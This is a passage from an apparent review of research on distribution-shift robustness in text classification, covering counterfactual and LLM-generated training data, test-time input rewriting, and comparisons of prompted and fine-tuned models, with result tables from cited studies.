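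In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a contrastive loss for the same purpose. It pulls the representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The model can separate a text from its edited copy using only the edited words, but it also needs the context to separate the text from the others in the batch, which differ from it throughout. Across BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and a sentence-embedding model, their method beat every alternative on three of the four new sources for each task, although they describe some of the improvements as slight. Their experiments also provide further evidence against plain CAD, which always trailed a contrastive method without counterfactual edits when T5 was used on sentiment.

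### Tests on newer models

Few researchers have tested CAD on LLMs, and the available results do not change the earlier conclusion. The most favourable result comes from question answering with very little data. *CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's answers. GPT-4o-mini chose a different answer of the same type, such as another person or date, and then rewrote the passage as little as possible to support it. Kehelella and Dutta kept an edited passage only if the teacher gave the new answer and relied on the passage to do so.

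T5 students distilled from 32 pairs of original and edited passages scored 8.77 points higher in exact match on TriviaQA than students distilled from original passages alone under the same few-shot budget. TriviaQA was one of the in-distribution tests, so this gain does not measure robustness to a shift. Kehelella and Dutta also report better results than the original-only baselines in tests that included three out-of-distribution datasets and Qwen2.5 models.

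These gains are compatible with Joshi and He's finding that CAD helps when examples are scarce. The task probably also suits CAD, because every edit changes the part of the passage that contains the answer. That part matters most for reading comprehension, so the edits are less likely to miss an important feature.

LLMs make counterfactual edits much cheaper, but the edits are not always valid. The survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) reports that LLM-written counterfactuals can reduce spurious correlations in sentiment analysis and NLI, but may be of poor quality for harder tasks such as identifying the relation between two named entities. *SALAD* (2025) avoids some of the difficulty in NLI by leaving out the neutral label and asking an LLM only to turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa.

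In *Macro*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit texts until the models' own predictions changed, which is easier to check than whether the correct label changed. Gemma 3 4B succeeded in 62% of attempts on one topic-classification dataset and 53% on another, averaged over seven languages. After training that rewarded successful and small edits, these rates rose to 68% and 60%. A developer who added edits like these to a training set without checking them would risk mislabeling many of them.

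## Does it help if a language model writes the extra examples?

Training examples written by an LLM can raise accuracy on text from new sources, but in most tests the gain is only a few points, and it shrinks as the trained model gets larger. They have helped most when the LLM wrote new material, such as whole passages, and least when it reworded or added to existing texts. An LLM can also rewrite each test input before it goes to an already trained classifier. This has given BERT larger gains than augmented training data usually does, though part of the improvement comes from one perturbed test set, and the LLM has to run again for every input.

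### From rewording to new text

EDA and similar methods can only rearrange or replace words in an existing text. An LLM can also write about a new subject or in a new style. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares augmentation methods, including two kinds of LLM prompt. The LLM is told either to paraphrase a sentence, keeping its meaning and emotion, or to write a new sentence that differs from several given sentences from the same category.

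Developers usually work through four steps.

1. They write a prompt that specifies the label and perhaps the domain or length, often with a few real examples. Choosing these examples carefully seldom matters. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Use Random Selection for Now*, found that it only occasionally beat random choice on OOD data, and then by little.
2. They sample many outputs from the LLM.
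3. They filter out malformed or mislabelled examples. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used a second pass in which the model chose a label without knowing the intended one, and kept an example only if the two labels matched. This filter misses any error that both passes make.
4. They mix the remaining examples with real data and fine-tune the classifier as usual.

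LLM paraphrasing alone has much the same limits as older augmentation methods. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared the two in 267,300 fine-tuning runs, all tested in-distribution. In most cases, the results of LLM paraphrasing were statistically indistinguishable from those of a method that inserts words predicted by BERT. The LLM's advantage was largest with 5 to 20 original examples per label.

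### New passages for question answering

In *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha (2023) generated passages as well as questions. They took one question from each SQuAD passage and asked GPT-3.5 for a paragraph that answers it. A smaller model trained on SQuAD then wrote questions and answers about the new paragraph. A round-trip filter kept a pair only if a question-answering model gave the same answer from the paragraph.

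They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and tested it on the shifted versions of SQuAD that Miller, Krauth and colleagues had collected. The table gives F1.

| Training data | SQuAD (ID) | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Amazon | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Generated | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Real and generated, equal amounts | 92.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 81.7 |

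Adding generated data to the real data raised F1 by 2.3 points on SQuAD and, on the shifted tests, by 2.5 points on the New York Times, 0.4 on Amazon and 1.6 on Reddit. Miller and colleagues had found that each extra point on SQuAD usually comes with about one more on each shifted test, so the gains on the shifted tests are no larger than expected from the gain on SQuAD. A model trained on generated data alone had a smaller drop from SQuAD to Amazon (7.1 points, against 10.5 with real data), but it was less accurate on every test.

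The new passages were essential to the OOD gains. When Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha kept the SQuAD passages and generated only new questions, F1 rose from 90.4 to 91.5 on SQuAD but fell from 86.4 to 85.7 on the New York Times and from 79.9 to 77.4 on Amazon. Extra questions about the same Wikipedia passages don't expose a model to prose from other sources.

They also generated questions about other paragraphs sampled from Wikipedia. F1 rose to 93.4 on SQuAD but fell to 79.4 on the New York Times. They take this as further evidence that GPT-3.5's paragraphs supply useful variety. However, the share of exactly correct answers on the New York Times rose from 76.1% to 78.1% in the same experiment. The two scores normally move together, so one may be an error. Using twice as much generated as real data brought no consistent further gain.

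### New domains for inference

*A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 685,000 examples that two LLMs generated to cover many domains at once. The first LLM proposed domains and wrote premises for 38 of them, including recipes, legal documents and phone conversations. The second, adapted to the task with MNLI examples, wrote a hypothesis and label for each premise.

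They trained T5 models on the generated data and tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for judging whether a text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a model that ranks every consistent text above every inconsistent one.

| Model | Best single existing dataset | MNLI, ANLI and WANLI combined | Generated data |
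|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small (60 million parameters) | 65.2 | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| T5 large (770 million) | 81.5 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| T5 XXL (11 billion) | 83.7 | 85.7 | 85.8 |

The combined datasets have about as many training examples as the generated one, so quantity does not explain the 6.7-point advantage for the small model. That advantage disappears for the largest model. Generated data designed for the task did better still. T5 XXL scored 88.1 after training on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written news summaries that an LLM labelled for consistency.

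### Rewriting the test input

In test-time augmentation, the developer leaves the classifier unchanged and gives it several versions of each input. This is useful when retraining is expensive or the classifier is available only through an API. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, call their version LLM-TTA. For each input, an LLM with 7 billion parameters receives 16 unlabelled examples from the classifier's training data and rewrites the input four times in their style. BERT then classifies the original x₀ and the rewrites x₁ to x₄, and the method averages the probability of each label c:

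p̄(c) = (1/5) · Σᵢ p(c | xᵢ)

Suppose BERT gives a tweet a probability of 0.45 for "negative" and 0.40 for "positive", while its probabilities for the four rewrites average 0.30 and 0.60. The averages across all five texts are 0.33 and 0.56, so the prediction changes to "positive". For models that output only a label, the method takes a majority vote.

O'Brien and colleagues tested LLM-TTA on the BOSS sentiment and toxicity sets, plus news stories rewritten as social media posts. BERT's out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.2% on sentiment, from 53.9% to 61.1% on toxicity and from 88.6% to 89.7% on news, an average gain of 4.48 points. T5 gained 2.66 points on average, and Falcon-7b, a prompted LLM, lost 0.67. The rewriting LLM scored 71.8% on toxicity when it labeled the text directly, so a developer would do better to use the LLM alone on that task. The LLM was less accurate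 than BERT on sentiment and news.

To save computation, they also tried rewriting only the inputs for which BERT's predictions were uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread, and set the threshold using labelled ID data. This reduced the number of rewrites by 57.74% on average, but much of the saving came from news, where only 3.8% of inputs still needed rewriting, compared with 56.5% for sentiment and 66.5% for toxicity. Selective rewriting kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points of improvement on sentiment and 4.5 of the 7.2 on toxicity.

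### Constraining the rewriter

The LLM-TTA prompt lets the LLM change details of the text, which can change the correct label. *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation* (Song, Ojo and Curry, 2026) introduced BA-TTA to reduce this risk. Its prompt asks for changes to style only and names what must stay the same. For toxicity, the LLM must keep every insult word for word and aim it at the same target.

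The table gives average accuracy when both methods use the rewriting LLM from the original LLM-TTA study. The last three columns leave out AdvCivil, the perturbed test set in BOSS.

| Classifier | All seven sets: no rewriting | LLM-TTA | BA-TTA | Without AdvCivil: no rewriting | LLM-TTA | BA-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT | 58.1 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
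| Llama-2 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 63.8 |

On AdvCivil, BA-TTA raised BERT's accuracy from 30.5% to 67.2%. A rewriter can correct AdvCivil's typos, so this gain may resemble self-denoising more than adaptation to a new source. Excluding AdvCivil, BA-TTA beat LLM-TTA by only 0.2 points for T5 and BERT, though by 2.2 for Llama-2. LLM-TTA's improvement on toxicity also came almost entirely from AdvCivil. On ToxiGen, LLM-TTA lowered BERT's accuracy from 66.7% to 63.2%.

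The constraints mattered much more when GPT-4o did the rewriting. Across the six sets other than AdvCivil, BA-TTA then raised average accuracy by 4.6 to 5.7 points, depending on the classifier, while LLM-TTA lowered it by 0.1 to 2.3 points. BA-TTA's gains are among the largest on new sources for either remedy. Some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's own judgement, because a capable model required to preserve a sentiment can also make it more obvious.

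Song and colleagues found that some rewrites stayed too close to the original wording to help, some changed the meaning, and others invented or weakened details. These failures were most common on short, implicit statements such as those in ToxiGen, where it is hard to change the style without changing the meaning.

An LLM can also answer several paraphrases of a question, with the final answer chosen by vote. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) found an average gain of 1.8 points for Claude 4.5 Haiku on six benchmarks that were not designed to test distribution shift. Adding random typos instead of paraphrasing made the answers disagree more often but improved accuracy less.

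### Paying once or for every input

A developer who augments the training data pays for generation once, and the finished classifier runs at its normal speed. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky estimated that making 15 new versions of each of 100 examples per label with an LLM costs about $5 and takes about 70 minutes. Inserting words with BERT cost about $0.30 and took 40 minutes.

With test-time augmentation, processing time grows with the number of inputs. In Song and colleagues' tests, BA-TTA's four rewrites took an average of 2.6 seconds for a movie review and 5.6 seconds for an AdvCivil comment, using LLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 2.6 seconds each, a million inputs processed one at a time would take 30 days. Fewer rewrites may be enough, since LLM-TTA's accuracy mostly levelled off after two.

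### Wrong labels

Khan and Misri measured the effect of wrong labels on a 395-million-parameter encoder that chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 LLM-written examples after replacing some of the labels. With 10% replaced at random, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. It fell by 3.4 points with 20% replaced and by 8.7 with 40%.

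Label errors did more damage when they followed a pattern. Replacing 20% of labels lowered the score by 7.4 points when the wrong label was always the option that the model already tended to confuse with the correct one. Real LLM errors may tend to follow this pattern. A second LLM disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and on multiple-choice questions it picked the easily confused option in 16 of 33 disagreements. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate would lower the score by 0.1 to 1.3 points. They did only one training run at each noise level. Every test example came from the same generator, so the loss could be different under distribution shift.

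Error rates can also be much higher than 3.5%. In a sample of Hosseini and colleagues' NLI data, the generated label matched the majority of three human annotators only 80.4% of the time, although some of the disputed examples were ambiguous. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that RoBERTa stopped improving earlier when trained on LLM labels than on reference labels. It also did poorly on rare classes, and its predictions varied more between training runs, even when a larger LLM supplied the labels.

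### Uniform style and the generator's habits

Generated examples may repeat the same patterns more often than human-written ones. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama-2-7B to write examples in the style of MNLI. In 3.9% of the generated entailment examples, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 1.6% in the real data. Such overlap is a spurious cue for entailment, so Zhang and Pavlick expected further training on the generated examples to lower accuracy on HANS.

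Generated examples helped in some settings but not consistently. Real data usually helped more on HANS, or did less harm. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis was more common under every label in the generated data, so it predicted entailment only slightly better than in the real data. Of the examples with full overlap, 92% of the generated ones were entailments, against 90% of the real ones. When Zhang and Pavlick selected generated examples so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment.

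Rewriting can also make specialist text more generic. *Label-Aware Pseudo-Training Sample Generation for Text Classification* (Yousefi Jordehi, Mirroshandel and Rambow, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which ChatGPT tended to replace technical terms with everyday ones. Writing new examples from scratch often worked better than rewriting, particularly in technical fields.

If a developer doesn't specify the domains, an LLM's examples may not cover the ones they need. When Hosseini and colleagues left the domains up to their LLM, its output was skewed towards certain kinds of forum, so they selected 38 domains by hand and sampled them evenly. They also tried a smaller generator with 3 billion parameters, but many of its hypotheses just copied part of the premise or added a negation. Training a classifier on those would have reinforced the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

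## Are prompted models more robust than fine-tuned ones, and do demonstrations explain the difference?

Prompted models often lose less accuracy under distribution shift than fine-tuned models, but demonstrations explain only part of the difference. LLMs given only an instruction already have much of the advantage. When researchers have prompted and fine-tuned the same model, fine-tuning has usually done at least as well on shifted data. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than whether it is prompted or fine-tuned.

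### The 350-model study of question answering

Awadalla and colleagues tested models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset, and the 15 out-of-distribution datasets included news stories, film plots, medical articles and school textbooks. They tried full fine-tuning with a head that marks the answer, fine-tuning models to write out the answer, parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, and robustness training with FreeLB and a related method, RXF. They also tested zero-shot prompting and in-context learning with one or four SQuAD examples.

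They measured effective robustness against the trend of the fully fine-tuned models. Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models all followed the same trend when they used a head to mark the answer. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, effective robustness was not strongly related to size. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and robustness training made no noticeable difference. The zero-shot and ICL models, however, were well above the trend.

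The model with the highest SQuAD score was fully fine-tuned. Its average OOD score was about the same as the best ICL model's, although it was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD. The ICL model was more robust only in that its score dropped less between SQuAD and the OOD datasets. Some of the fine-tuned model's lead probably came from learning SQuAD's conventions, such as how much of a phrase to include in an answer, which are less useful on other datasets. SQuAD is also not really ID for a zero-shot model, so effective robustness may overstate that model's advantage.

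Demonstrations cannot be the main cause of the advantage in this study, because zero-shot models had it too. Awadalla and colleagues' experiments with small training sets suggest that the advantage comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning gradually removes it. Models trained to write out the answer were more robust than models trained with a head. Of these, two of the larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were especially robust. However, the effective robustness of the GPT models fell as the number of SQuAD examples grew from 16 to 1,024. Their OOD scores did not necessarily fall, because their SQuAD scores were rising.

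The pattern did not hold on SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results. There, the prompted models were less robust than the fine-tuned ones, except for GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage in the ICL prompts to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have lowered some scores by removing the answer from long passages.

### Fine-tuned models and LLMs on BOSS

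Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with LLMs on all five BOSS tasks and found that fine-tuned models are better on ID data, while LLMs with demonstrations are better on OOD data. The fine-tuned models were the plain T5 and DeBERTa models from their augmentation tests. The LLMs included text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest. The scores come from the paper's first version (June 2023), but the final version (October 2023) reaches the same conclusion.

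The table averages the scores for each task's three OOD sets. The demonstrations came from the task's ID dataset.

| Test sets | Fine-tuned model | text-davinci-003, zero-shot | With demonstrations | gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 57.5 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity | 59.6 | 66.2 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 45.5 | 46.0 | 53.2 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
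| Named entities | 54.2 | 38.4 | 48.5 | 38.3 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 50.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| All 15 OOD sets | 53.5 | 56.0 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| All five ID sets | 88.4 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 67.8 |

With demonstrations, the LLMs scored 4.7 to 7.3 points higher than the fine-tuned models on the OOD sets and 15 to 21 points lower on the ID sets. However, the OOD comparison is biased towards the LLMs, because BOSS consists of test sets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, and the LLMs may have seen some of them in pretraining.

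### The zero-shot effect and the demonstration effect

The lead of an LLM with demonstrations over a fine-tuned model is the sum of two differences:

ICL − fine-tuned = (zero-shot − fine-tuned) + (ICL − zero-shot)

The first difference is the effect of replacing the fine-tuned model with an LLM that receives only an instruction. The second is the effect of adding demonstrations. On the sentiment set DynaSent, the fine-tuned model scored 47.38%. The LLM gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.46% zero-shot and 77.18% with demonstrations:

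77.18 − 47.38 = (74.46 − 47.38) + (77.18 − 74.46)

29.80 = 27.08 + 2.72

About 27 of the 30 points therefore come without any demonstrations. DynaSent is an extreme case, partly because it was so hard for the fine-tuned model. Across all 15 OOD sets, gpt-3.5-turbo leads by 4.7 points, with 3.2 from the zero-shot model and 1.6 from the demonstrations (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Demonstrations contribute more for text-davinci-003, accounting for 4.9 points of its 7.3-point lead.

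Much of the gain from demonstrations comes from named entity recognition. The LLM has to find every name, sort the names into the dataset's categories and write the result in a fixed format, which is easier to show than to describe. Demonstrations raised OOD scores on this task by 5.3 points for gpt-3.5-turbo and 10.1 for text-davinci-003, but both LLMs still did worse than the fine-tuned model. On the other 12 OOD sets, gpt-3.5-turbo without demonstrations scored 7.9 points higher than the fine-tuned model, and demonstrations added 0.6. For text-davinci-003, the lead was 7.1 points and demonstrations added 3.5.

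The results behind these averages vary widely between models and datasets. On ContractNLI, demonstrations raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 37.40% to 55.33% but lowered that of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, from 68.18% to 19.30%. LLaMA-7B's zero-shot score is suspicious because it was the highest of any model on ContractNLI, yet the same model scored only 32.81% on MNLI and 26.83% on ANLI, where random guessing among three labels would give about 33%.

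Demonstrations improved LLaMA-7B on 10 of the 15 OOD sets but lowered its average from 37.1% to 34.6%. On toxicity, its accuracy rose from 67.72% to 89.70% on Civil Comments, the ID set, but fell from 43.70% to 20.17% on AdvCivil. The demonstrations may have led it to give almost every comment the same label. T0-3B without demonstrations scored 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil, so the two models' scores add up to about 100% on each set. In a task with two labels, this would happen if one model always chose one label and the other model always chose the other.

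### Demonstrations from the test's own source

If demonstrations worked by teaching an LLM about a new source, examples from that source should help more than examples from the ID dataset. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the 10 OOD sets that had a training split and whose examples fit in the prompt. The table shows the change in score, in points, when demonstrations from the same source as the test set replaced ID ones.

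| Model | Average of eight sets for other tasks | AdversarialQA | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | +0.2 | +3.5 | +6.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +4.2 |

Outside question answering, the matching demonstrations were on average no better than the ID ones, and for text-davinci-003 they were somewhat worse. This makes sense if demonstrations mainly show an LLM what the task is and how to write its answer. Sentiment labels are the same for product reviews and tweets, so a product review can illustrate them as well as a tweet can. The ID examples may even have been clearer, since several OOD sets consist of deliberately difficult texts.

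In question answering, the form of the task changes between datasets. Yuan and colleagues suggest that passages differ in length and questions in style, so examples from the same source as the test data give the LLM more precise instructions. Even in question answering, the benefit was uneven, with nearly all of LLaMA-7B's gain coming from NewsQA.

### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

The LLMs tested on BOSS were larger than the fine-tuned models and had different pretraining, so most of the zero-shot effect could come from the LLM rather than from prompting. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing the two methods on the same models, seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model was given either 16 demonstrations or 16 training examples, taken from MNLI or a smaller inference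 dataset, RTE. The OOD test was the word-overlap part of HANS.

Fine-tuning matched or beat in-context learning at most model sizes. With RTE examples, the fine-tuned models were 12 points more accurate on HANS at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points more accurate at 13 billion, but 2 points less accurate at 30 billion. With MNLI examples, fine-tuning was 9 points more accurate at 6.7 billion and 8 points more accurate at 13 billion, and the two methods were equally accurate at 30 billion. Below 6.7 billion parameters, the methods differed little because most of these models did no better than always choosing the more common label.

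The same results show how comparing models of different sizes can mislead. With RTE examples, the 30-billion-parameter model with demonstrations was 11 points more accurate than the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model but 2 points less accurate than the fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model. The first comparison alone would look like strong evidence for ICL.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the larger models on more examples, up to 128, made them more accurate on HANS. This is compatible with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that effective robustness fell with more training, because OOD accuracy can rise even as it drops further below the level that ID accuracy predicts. Results varied widely between samples of training examples and between stages of the same training run. In one experiment, 50 labelled OOD examples were enough to identify the stages that generalised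 well. HANS is a challenge set, though, so the study does not show how the methods compare on text from a new source.

### Hate speech from other datasets

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, make a similar comparison with newer models and more natural shifts. They fine-tuned eight LLMs with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, on one of three hate-speech datasets. They then tested each on the other two datasets and two further test sets. For the zero-shot tests, they asked an instruction-tuned version of each LLM whether a text was hate speech. They also fine-tuned four encoder-only models.

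The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the four datasets not used for training. The zero-shot scores differ between rows only because the test sets differ. The encoder average leaves out DeBERTa, which in one case scored 14.9 on its own training source, a sign that something had gone wrong.

| Training dataset | BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, fine-tuned | Eight LLMs, zero-shot | Eight LLMs, fine-tuned |
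|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 74.4 | 75.6 | 88.4 |
| HateXplain | 69.2 | 77.3 | 82.2 |
| Stormfront | 70.3 | 72.7 | 83.4 |

Zero-shot LLMs did better than fine-tuned encoders on average, but by only 1.2 points in one case and 2.4 in another. Fine-tuning the LLMs on a different dataset brought a much larger gain. The fine-tuned LLMs beat their zero-shot versions in 23 of the 24 combinations of LLM and training dataset, the exception being Mistral 24B, which scored 80.3 zero-shot and 65.8 after training on HateXplain. Fine-tuning therefore does not in itself make models less robust. Even the smallest LLM, with 1 billion parameters, scored 85.1 after training on Measuring Hate Speech, about 11 points more than BERT. This suggests that much of the encoders' poor transfer comes from the encoders themselves.

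The zero-shot prompts in this comparison contained no demonstrations. Girón and colleagues also tried a method that asks the LLM ten narrower questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group, and includes a few demonstrations with each question. A small decision tree, trained on another hate-speech dataset, turns the ten answers into a prediction. The method nearly always beat the zero-shot prompt and beat the fine-tuned LLM in eight of 24 combinations. The demonstrations, the narrower questions and the trained tree may all have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

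*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for an LLM fine-tuned on several hate-speech datasets at once. Versions trained with one dataset left out generally still beat zero-shot prompting on that dataset. None of the few-shot prompts in the study beat the zero-shot prompt.

### Where fine-tuned encoders still win

When labelled data from the right source are available, an encoder-only model can match or beat a much larger prompted LLM. Edwards and Camacho-Collados compared models on 16 text-classification datasets and found that fine-tuned encoders beat LLMs with demonstrations on most tasks (cited in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, 2026). *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025) reports that in humour classification, fine-tuned RoBERTa matched a fine-tuned GPT-4o and beat every zero-shot and few-shot model in the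 study. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) found that LLMs, including GPT-5, did not consistently beat the best fine-tuned encoder.

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured the effect of demonstrations on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately. The table gives F1 averaged over the classes.

| Benchmark | Best encoder | GPT-4o, zero-shot | With demonstrations | Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | With demonstrations |
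|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (movie reviews) | 94.84 | 96.11 | 96.16 | 96.45 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 (short movie-review phrases) | 94.42 | 87.00 | 90.45 | 91.78 | 94.41 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.63 | 87.93 | 89.65 | 91.35 | 90.56 |

Demonstrations helped most on SST-2, made almost no difference on IMDb and lowered Claude's score on AG News. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that, at January 2026 prices, they would raise the cost of classifying a million IMDb reviews with GPT-4o from $843 to $1,538, compared with $33 for RoBERTa. All these tests were in-distribution for the encoders, so they compare the models before any shift and don't measure how much accuracy either kind would lose under one.

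LLMs have more trouble with disguised hate speech. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on Chinese posts in three forms: the original text, a version with some words replaced by emoji, and a version with some words replaced by others that sound the same. The best encoder for each form was 89.6%, 85.4% and 84.5% accurate, respectively. Zero-shot Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.8%, 69.1% and 68.6%. GPT-4o did better than Qwen but worse than the encoders. Its F1 on the sound-alike version was 74.1, compared with 84.7 for the best encoder.

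The encoders had an important advantage because they trained on posts with the same kind of disguise as the test posts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the substitutions follow regular patterns, which an encoder can learn from labelled examples but which rarely appear in an LLM's pretraining data. The result therefore fits the earlier evidence that training on a perturbation often helps with that perturbation, but it does not show that an encoder would recognise a new disguise.

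*Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in noisy Bangla text, found that noise hurt encoders more than LLMs. XLM-R large, a multilingual encoder, lost an average of 11.4 points of F1, while an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.7. Llama's small drop is less impressive because its F1 on clean text was only 57.6. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text narrowed the gap between the encoders and the LLMs considerably.

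LLMs have a clearer advantage when the answer depends on facts that a training set cannot cover. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise false statements. Zero-shot LLaMA-3-8B was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the best fine-tuned encoder, even though the encoder had trained on examples from the same dataset.

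## When do demonstrations lower accuracy on shifted inputs?

Demonstrations can lower accuracy on shifted inputs when a model can already do the task and the demonstrations all show one kind of text. The losses are largest in small models and can grow with more demonstrations. When a model has to infer an unfamiliar rule from the demonstrations, adding more usually helps, even if the test inputs differ somewhat from the demonstrations.

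### Demonstrations from another domain or dialect

On BOSS, in-distribution demonstrations raised the average out-of-distribution score of two OpenAI models but lowered that of LLaMA-7B. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar, 2025) reports results on several text-classification tasks in which the demonstrations and test inputs differed by domain, adversarial writing or dialect. Accuracy was significantly lower than in-distribution accuracy, and it fell further with more demonstrations.

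In the same study, zero-shot prompts that described the target text, for instance by stating that it was a tweet, were as accurate as few-shot prompts with demonstrations from the test's own domain. This result held across six families of open models. Much of the benefit of matching demonstrations may therefore come from information about the source, which a short description can supply.

An earlier method, *Gen-Z* (2023), works similarly. The user writes a description of each label that also names the source, such as "This tweet is positive" and "This tweet is negative". The method picks the label whose description makes the input text most probable under the model. Across six families of open models, it beat zero-shot and few-shot baselines on standard benchmarks, and its results were less sensitive to prompt wording.

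Demonstrations can lower accuracy if their text is far enough from the test inputs. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that replaced the text of each demonstration with a random sentence from an outside corpus but kept the same label set and format. Accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and prompting method. In one of those three, GPT-J on multiple-choice tasks, it fell below the accuracy with no demonstrations. However, users normally choose correct examples of the task, not random sentences.

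### Correct demonstrations with edited text

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited demonstrations while keeping them correct. For sentiment analysis, they used movie-review sentences in the style of SST-2. One positive example was "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful." They changed "can" to "can't", which makes the sentence negative, and changed the label to match.

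Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. The number of edited demonstrations ranged from none to all 32, and the results were averaged over 100 random runs. The table gives percent accuracy on unedited test sentences for 11 of the 15 models. Its last column comes from a control experiment in which the text of every demonstration was replaced with a neutral fact such as "The sun rises in the east."

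| Model | No demonstrations | 32 unedited | 24 of 32 edited | All 32 edited | All 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
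| Gemma-4 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B fell to 56.9%, not far above guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B fell to 66.0%. With no demonstrations, they scored 96.4% and 98.2%, according to Qiu and colleagues' full results. (Their main text instead gives these as the scores the models fell from.) The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models lost less than a point. Larger models did not always lose less, since Llama-2-70B lost 12.4 points and Llama-2-13B only 2.7.

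Keeping a few demonstrations unedited prevented most of the accuracy loss. When 24 of the 32 demonstrations were edited, 13 of the 15 models lost less than 4 points compared with when none were edited.

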